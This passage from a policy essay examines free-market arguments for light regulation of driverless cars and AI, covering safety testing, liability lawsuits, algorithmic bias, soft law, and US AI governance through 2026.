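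The difficulty of proving safety through test drives supports the Mercatus case, because a regulator who demanded such proof would in effect ban the cars. But it also means that nobody could have known in 2016 whether the first cars would be twice as safe as human drivers. Injuries are far more common than deaths and so easier to measure, but a few million miles would be enough only if the cars injured nobody. If they injured people about as often as human drivers do, measuring the rate would take tens or even hundreds of millions of miles. Kalra and Paddock recommended other methods of testing, along with regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

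RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017) supports the main Mercatus claim more directly. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared a policy that allows driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across 500 scenarios, waiting never saved more lives in the long run. In one pair of scenarios from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), introducing cars in 2020 that are 10% safer saves 1.1 million lives by 2070, while waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect cars saves 580,000.

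RAND's permissive policy still requires someone to check that a car meets a safety threshold, whereas permissionless innovation sets no such threshold. Kalra also warned that a backlash against one crash could "grind the industry to a halt" and might cause more deaths than anything else. She concluded that the right time to introduce driverless cars is probably when they are somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, which develops driverless vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

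### What NHTSA did next

NHTSA dropped the idea of premarket approval in its next guidance, the voluntary *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (September 2017). There is no good evidence that the Mercatus filing caused the change. A new administration that favoured deregulation had taken office in January, and NHTSA had acknowledged in 2016 that it would need a new law and far more resources for premarket approval. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which gave it crash data but no power to approve cars in advance.

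Older rules were a more definite obstacle. Thierer and Watney quote Paul Brubaker, a former transport official, who counted 286 references to human drivers in the federal standards and said a fully self-driving vehicle would violate more than a third of them. A company that wanted to build a car without a steering wheel therefore needed an exemption, as General Motors did in 2019.

Huddleston and Skorup supported the company with a legal argument. For most exemptions, a manufacturer has to show that its vehicle is at least as safe as the standard requires. For a low-emission vehicle, it only has to show that the exemption would not "unreasonably lower the safety level". General Motors' car was electric, so Huddleston and Skorup argued that NHTSA could not insist on equal safety. In a footnote, they questioned whether the law should favour low-emission vehicles at all.

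The argument is hard to reconcile with Huddleston and Skorup's claim that driverless cars will probably be safer than human drivers. If the cars are safer, a company should be able to accept the stricter test. Huddleston and Skorup could answer that a new car may be safer even if its maker can't prove it, a difficulty Kalra and Paddock had described. To show the harm from delay, they cited the 2016 model and RAND's worst case of half a million lives, but they left out Kalra's warning about a backlash. General Motors withdrew its request in 2020, before NHTSA had ruled on it. That year NHTSA granted Nuro an exemption for a small delivery vehicle that carries no people.

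### The record on the road

Thierer and Watney had warned that companies would move to places with lighter rules. A month after they filed, Uber moved its test cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. California had revoked the cars' registrations because Uber refused to apply for a permit. On 18 March 2018 one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe.

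The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept reclassifying her and never predicted her path correctly. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings, and the safety driver was watching a video on a phone. The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. An approval process for finished cars might not have covered a test vehicle, but a modest review of Uber's testing plan could have caught some of these failings. That spring, the motoring association AAA found that 73% of American drivers were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63% in late 2017.

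The crash that ended Cruise's expansion happened under stricter rules. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California had given Cruise permits in advance, but this did not prevent the accident. Three weeks later the state suspended the permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise halted driverless operations across the country, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024. Cruise's competitors kept operating despite the backlash.

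Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project, now provides the best evidence for the optimism about safety in the Mercatus papers. Fortune ("Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...", November 2026) reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, which makes them more than five times as safe by this measure, well above the starting assumption in the 2016 model. Waymo did the analysis itself, but outside researchers can check much of it against the crash reports that NHTSA requires. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because at the national rate human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance.

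The forecast of rapid adoption has proved much less accurate. The model assumed the changeover would start in 2017, but Waymo's 270 million miles are less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. Federal premarket approval cannot have caused the delay, because it never took effect. The old vehicle standards and state permits may have slowed some companies, but the technology also took far longer than the industry had promised. Waymo's success is not clear evidence for one kind of regulation over another, because the company expanded both in Arizona, which had few restrictions, and in California, where it needed permits.

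On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. The state restricted the cars only on freeways, where they had malfunctioned, and it acted before anyone had been injured and could sue.

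## Courts, existing law and soft law in place of new rules

The Mercatus authors would normally have regulators wait for the injury and the lawsuit. They set out what should replace new rules in a ten-point checklist, which Thierer and Wilt wrote in 2016 and Thierer and colleagues reprinted a year later as a blueprint for AI. It advises policymakers to:

1. make permissionless innovation the default, and defend it
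2. find and remove barriers to entry and innovation
3. protect freedom of speech
4. keep and expand the immunity of intermediaries, such as websites, from liability for what others do with their services
5. rely on existing law and on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case
6. give insurers and competitors time to respond
7. encourage industry to regulate itself and adopt best practices
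8. educate the public, and wait for social norms to adapt
9. pass narrow laws for problems that are truly hard
10. keep checking that policies pass a strict cost-benefit test

New laws come ninth, so the Mercatus approach relies mostly on courts, existing law and soft law. The economist Steven Shavell, whose textbook Thierer and Hagemann cite, examined in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when lawsuits control risk better than regulation. Lawsuits work better where a company knows more about its product's dangers than a regulator could, and they cost little when nothing goes wrong. They work badly where a company could not pay for the harm, or where victims are unlikely to sue because they cannot tell who harmed them. By this standard, the Mercatus approach suits car crashes much better than it suits biased algorithms.

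### A driverless car crash in court

Suppose a driverless car turns across the path of a motorcycle and breaks the rider's leg. If a person had been driving, the rider could sue for negligence, or failure to take reasonable care, and the driver's insurer would normally pay. But the passenger only chose a destination, so the rider sues the manufacturer. Thierer and Hagemann list the grounds product liability law offers. The rider can argue that the company was careless, that the car's design was defective or that the company failed to warn of a danger. Under strict liability, a company has to pay for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care.

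The car maker may in turn blame the firm that supplied the software. Florida and Washington, DC, had already limited car makers' liability where another company installed the self-driving equipment. Thierer and Hagemann left most of these questions to judges. They quoted the Brookings scholar John Villasenor, who wrote that courts facing new products "have generally gotten things right".

Mercatus writers expected liability to shift towards manufacturers. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had argued that a seller who knows more about how people use its products can foresee more of the harm, so courts may expect more of that seller. A driverless car's maker collects data from its whole fleet and can correct a fault in every car, while the passenger can do almost nothing. Economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "least cost avoider". If a software fix costs $2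 million and would prevent $10 million in injuries, a company that has to pay for the injuries will make the fix.

Lloyd's, the insurance market, expected motor insurance to become more like product liability insurance, with insurers needing to know less about drivers and more about car models. If insurers charge more to cover a dangerous model, its maker has a reason to improve it, even without a regulator's involvement. Owners might keep some liability, for example if they interfered with the driving system.

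The least cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, is harder to identify when passengers have more choices. According to the National Academies' *A Look at the Legal Environment for Driverless Vehicles* (2016), legal responsibility will depend heavily on the points where people interact with the car. Some testing rules already treated whoever switched the car on as its legal operator. Future cars might offer a choice of driving styles, including "aggressive driving". If a passenger had chosen that style before a crash, the maker could argue that the passenger should share the cost.

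Later cases give the tort argument moderate support. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, on confidential terms. The family received compensation, but no court ruled on liability, and the common law can develop only through rulings. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The verdict fits the prediction that liability would move towards makers, but it came six years after the crash, and the plaintiffs needed an outside expert to recover data that Tesla had said it did not have.

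Lawsuits are a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. A company worth $10 billion can lose no more in a $1 trillion disaster than in a $10 billion one, so liability gives it little extra reason to guard against the larger disaster. Insurance doesn't solve this problem if insurers refuse to cover losses that large.

### Immunity for websites but not for car makers

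Some lawyers worried that lawsuits would bankrupt makers of useful driverless cars. John O'Rourke and Patrick Soon suggested that lawmakers might need to grant the makers immunity. Thierer and Hagemann thought the concern might be valid, because American courts generally do not make the losing side pay the winner's legal costs. But they wrote that overriding the courts should be "the last, not first, resort".

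The checklist, by contrast, recommends expanding immunity for intermediaries. The two positions are mostly compatible, because a website hosts what other people write, and those writers remain liable, whereas a car maker designs the machine that causes the injury. But the website is sometimes the least cost avoider, since it can easily delete a defamatory post, while the victim may be unable to find the anonymous author. Wider immunity therefore needs another justification, such as free speech or the cost to small sites of checking everything.

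General-purpose AI models fall between the two because the customer decides what to ask, as on a website, but the company's system writes the answer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company that a mother blamed for her son's suicide. The ruling is closer to what Thierer and Hagemann wrote about car makers than to the checklist.

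### Algorithms that discriminate

Unlike the injured motorcyclist, who knows that a car hit her, people whom an algorithm treats unfairly may never find out. Thierer and colleagues describe a study by Latanya Sweeney of Harvard, which found that searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting a criminal record, even for people who had none. They also discuss software that some judges consult before sentencing to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime.

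Two law professors wanted the government to inspect such systems. Frank Pasquale proposed a Federal Search Commission that could "peer into the black box of search" and look for illegitimate manipulation. Danielle Keats Citron wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to be able to audit companies' private software.

Thierer and colleagues object that reading the code of a learning system may reveal little, because much of its behaviour comes from data. They also see a "transparency paradox" in the proposals. The public still could not see the algorithm and would have to trust officials, whom industry might capture, but if companies published the details instead, people could game the system. They add that companies already have a commercial reason to correct bad results, and that Google helped fund Sweeney's research. They prefer voluntary disclosure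 and technical tools that can show a program followed the right procedure without revealing its code.

The point about code is sound, but it does not apply to audits that compare results, such as Sweeney's, which found the pattern without access to Google's code. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica compared risk scores with the later records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The software's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Statisticians have since shown that a score generally cannot be fair in both senses when the groups reoffend at different rates. An audit can reveal a disparity, but lawmakers or courts have to decide which kind of fairness the law requires.

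The commercial incentive is weaker than the paper suggests, because accurate predictions can still be unfair. If users click more often on an advertisement that matches their prejudices, showing it is profitable.

### Whether existing law is enough

Thierer and colleagues suggest that many of these problems may already fall under laws written to address human failings. They quote the law professor Anupam Chander, who called the human mind "the ultimate black box" and thought a deliberately racist algorithm less likely than a racist official. But they do not show how any particular statute would apply to a case.

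Housing advertisements are a fairly good case for the Mercatus authors' view that existing law can handle new technology. Journalists showed in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race, and in 2019 the federal housing department charged the company under the Fair Housing Act of 1968. In a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, the company, by then called Meta, agreed to drop one targeting tool and build a system to reduce racial disparities in who saw housing advertisements. But the settlement also required an outside reviewer to check the new system regularly, which is close to the kind of audit that the Mercatus authors opposed.

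Existing law was less help to Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a risk score produced by a company's software. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret. In July 2016 the state's supreme court ruled against him, though it required written warnings about the software's limits. A defendant who alleges racial discrimination under the Constitution generally has to prove intent, which is very difficult when a program produced the score.

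Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst described a further gap in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). If a hiring practice disadvantages one group, the employer can often defend it by showing that it relates to the job. A program that predicts performance well may pass this test even if its data reflect past prejudice. Rejected applicants also rarely know how the program treated everyone else. They need the company's records to show a pattern, but a court may not let them see those records until they have shown one.

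Public agencies could investigate on plaintiffs' behalf, but Thierer and colleagues were uneasy about that too. They criticised a 2014 White House report that urged agencies to plan how to investigate discriminatory uses of data, and an FTC report that promised action where such uses "could violate existing laws". They feared that vague threats of enforcement would discourage developers. Wanting clarity is reasonable, but existing law cannot replace new rules unless somebody enforces it. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination claims based on unequal results alone. That leaves more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs, who have the least access to evidence.

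The paper makes one clear exception, for police and court software, where it calls more public oversight "perhaps appropriate" because the government is using the software. Thierer and Hagemann had similarly asked for a new law requiring police to get a warrant before obtaining drivers' data from companies. Both positions are consistent with the writers' greater fear of state power. But a private tenant-screening program can also do serious harm, and a rejected applicant may know no more about it than Loomis knew about his score.

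### Soft law and the pacing problem

The papers propose soft law where courts and existing law leave a gap. The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Braden Allenby define soft law as arrangements that "create substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable", and Hagemann adopted their definition in the American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About Soft Law*. It includes official guidance, industry standards, codes of conduct and "sandboxes", in which regulators let companies try out a product under special rules. It also includes multistakeholder talks, where companies, officials and outside groups negotiate good practice.

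Hagemann, Huddleston Skees and Thierer, in *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, describe "the twilight of the traditional regulatory system" and its gradual replacement by soft law. They attribute the change largely to the pacing problem, in which technology develops ever faster while lawmaking does not. Thierer, in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022), adds that Congress has handed most decisions to agencies, which are also overwhelmed. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* makes a similar argument, that ordinary regulation is too slow for governments to respond quickly to problems that AI creates.

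Huddleston (2019), in *Soft Law and Emerging Technology in the States*, notes that slow lawmaking (the "pacing problem") sometimes lets a technology develop freely and sometimes holds it back. For example, federal car standards that assume a human driver hold back driverless cars, and guidance cannot repeal them.

The 2017 paper's examples of soft law include safety requirements for personal care robots, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in 2014, and the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016. A standard like the one for robots can influence companies even though no regulator enforces it. A hospital may refuse to buy a robot that does not meet it, and a court may treat a maker's failure to follow it as evidence of carelessness. To coordinate these efforts, Thierer and colleagues favour a proposal by Marchant and the ethicist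 Wendell Wallach for committees that would monitor a technology and recommend solutions but have no regulatory powers.

### Weak enforcement and hidden pressure

In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI*, researchers who had tested soft law programmes against more than 100 criteria reported that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they kept their promises. The researchers still favoured soft law, and found that it works better when people see it as legitimate and when someone can enforce it indirectly. A scientific journal, for example, can refuse to publish research that breaks a code.

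Soft law has a longer record in environmental policy. Coglianese, in *Environmental Soft Law As a Governance Strategy*, examined three voluntary programmes, including ISO's standard for environmental management. He concluded that soft law has much appeal but also limits that decision makers should recognise, according to Penn Law's *Prof. Coglianese assesses environmental soft law as a governance strategy* (2021). Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that American chemical companies in their industry's voluntary programme reduced their pollution more slowly than those outside it.

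The Mercatus Center's *Soft Law* acknowledges the complaint that soft law lacks enforcement power, but argues that it is better than precautionary rules that slow or prevent useful technology. This argument does not show that soft law is better than a narrow binding rule, such as a duty to report accidents.

Thierer and colleagues also raise the opposite danger, that soft law may have too much force. Without clear limits, they write, it could become "a kind of soft tyranny" in which agencies use threats to pursue policies that Congress never authorised, or a network for trading favours in which the strongest interests dominate. They point out that ordinary regulators face the same risks, but concede that informal capture may be harder to see and reverse. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, also asks in *Limits of ‘Soft Law’ Approach to Tech Regulation* whether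 such regulation can really be voluntary.

The 2017 paper cites the Commerce Department's codes of conduct, including one on biometrics, as examples of soft law in "quiet but effective operation". But in June 2015 nine privacy and consumer groups walked out of the department's talks on facial recognition. They said industry would not accept even a basic rule that companies must get consent before identifying a stranger in public. A year later, the remaining participants published a code without the groups most likely to object to it.

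### What the government adopted

NHTSA's driverless car guidance of September 2017 was soft law, "with no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism". In it, NHTSA invited companies to publish assessments of their own safety. After investigating Herzberg's death, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended in November 2019 that NHTSA require companies testing on public roads to submit these assessments, and that it evaluate them.

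Huddleston and Skorup called NHTSA's approach prudent but described soft law as "a second-best solution" and case-by-case exemptions as a stopgap until the agency updated its standards. NHTSA had issued guidance since 2013, long before the 2019 article on soft law, so the Mercatus authors were partly describing what agencies already did.

The White House later used language much closer to that of the Mercatus papers. In a February 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, President Trump called for fewer barriers to testing and using the technology, and gave the White House budget office 180 days to advise agencies on regulation. In its final memo, issued in November 2020, the office told agencies to avoid a "precautionary approach" that held AI to an "impossibly high standard", and to consider pilot programmes and voluntary standards before writing new rules.

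The resemblance is strong, but it does not show that officials drew on the Mercatus papers. Federal agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules for decades, and the Clinton administration had recommended light regulation of the internet in 1997. Other think tanks were making the same case about AI. The memo arrived 15 months late, which shows that soft law can have a pacing problem too. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho (2022), in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, found that about 88% of the agencies they examined had not published the plans the memo asked for.

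To address the problem of coercion, President Trump ordered agencies in October 2019 to put their guidance in searchable databases and not to treat it as binding. President Biden revoked the orders in January 2021.

### The voluntary system of 2026

In June 2026 another executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

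This is very close to what Thierer and colleagues had warned about. Export controls are binding law, but Congress passed them to govern what leaves the country, not to approve AI models. A company will also find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that has just forced a competitor to withdraw its products. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework", November 2026). A licensing law would normally give companies published criteria and a right of appeal. Without one, companies still faced prior restraint but had neither protection.

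The authors could reply that officials abused their power, and that a formal licensing agency might have done the same with more authority. But the authors' 2017 remedy was to give soft law clear boundaries and oversight. Congress would largely have to set any boundaries that bind the executive branch, and the authors had turned to soft law partly because Congress was too slow.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, looks more like the negotiated soft law described in the Mercatus papers. Reuters ("Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Audits could supply the checking that most soft law programmes lack, if the auditors are independent and publish what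 they find. The accord also risks capture, because rules that suit six large companies may be expensive for smaller ones. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.
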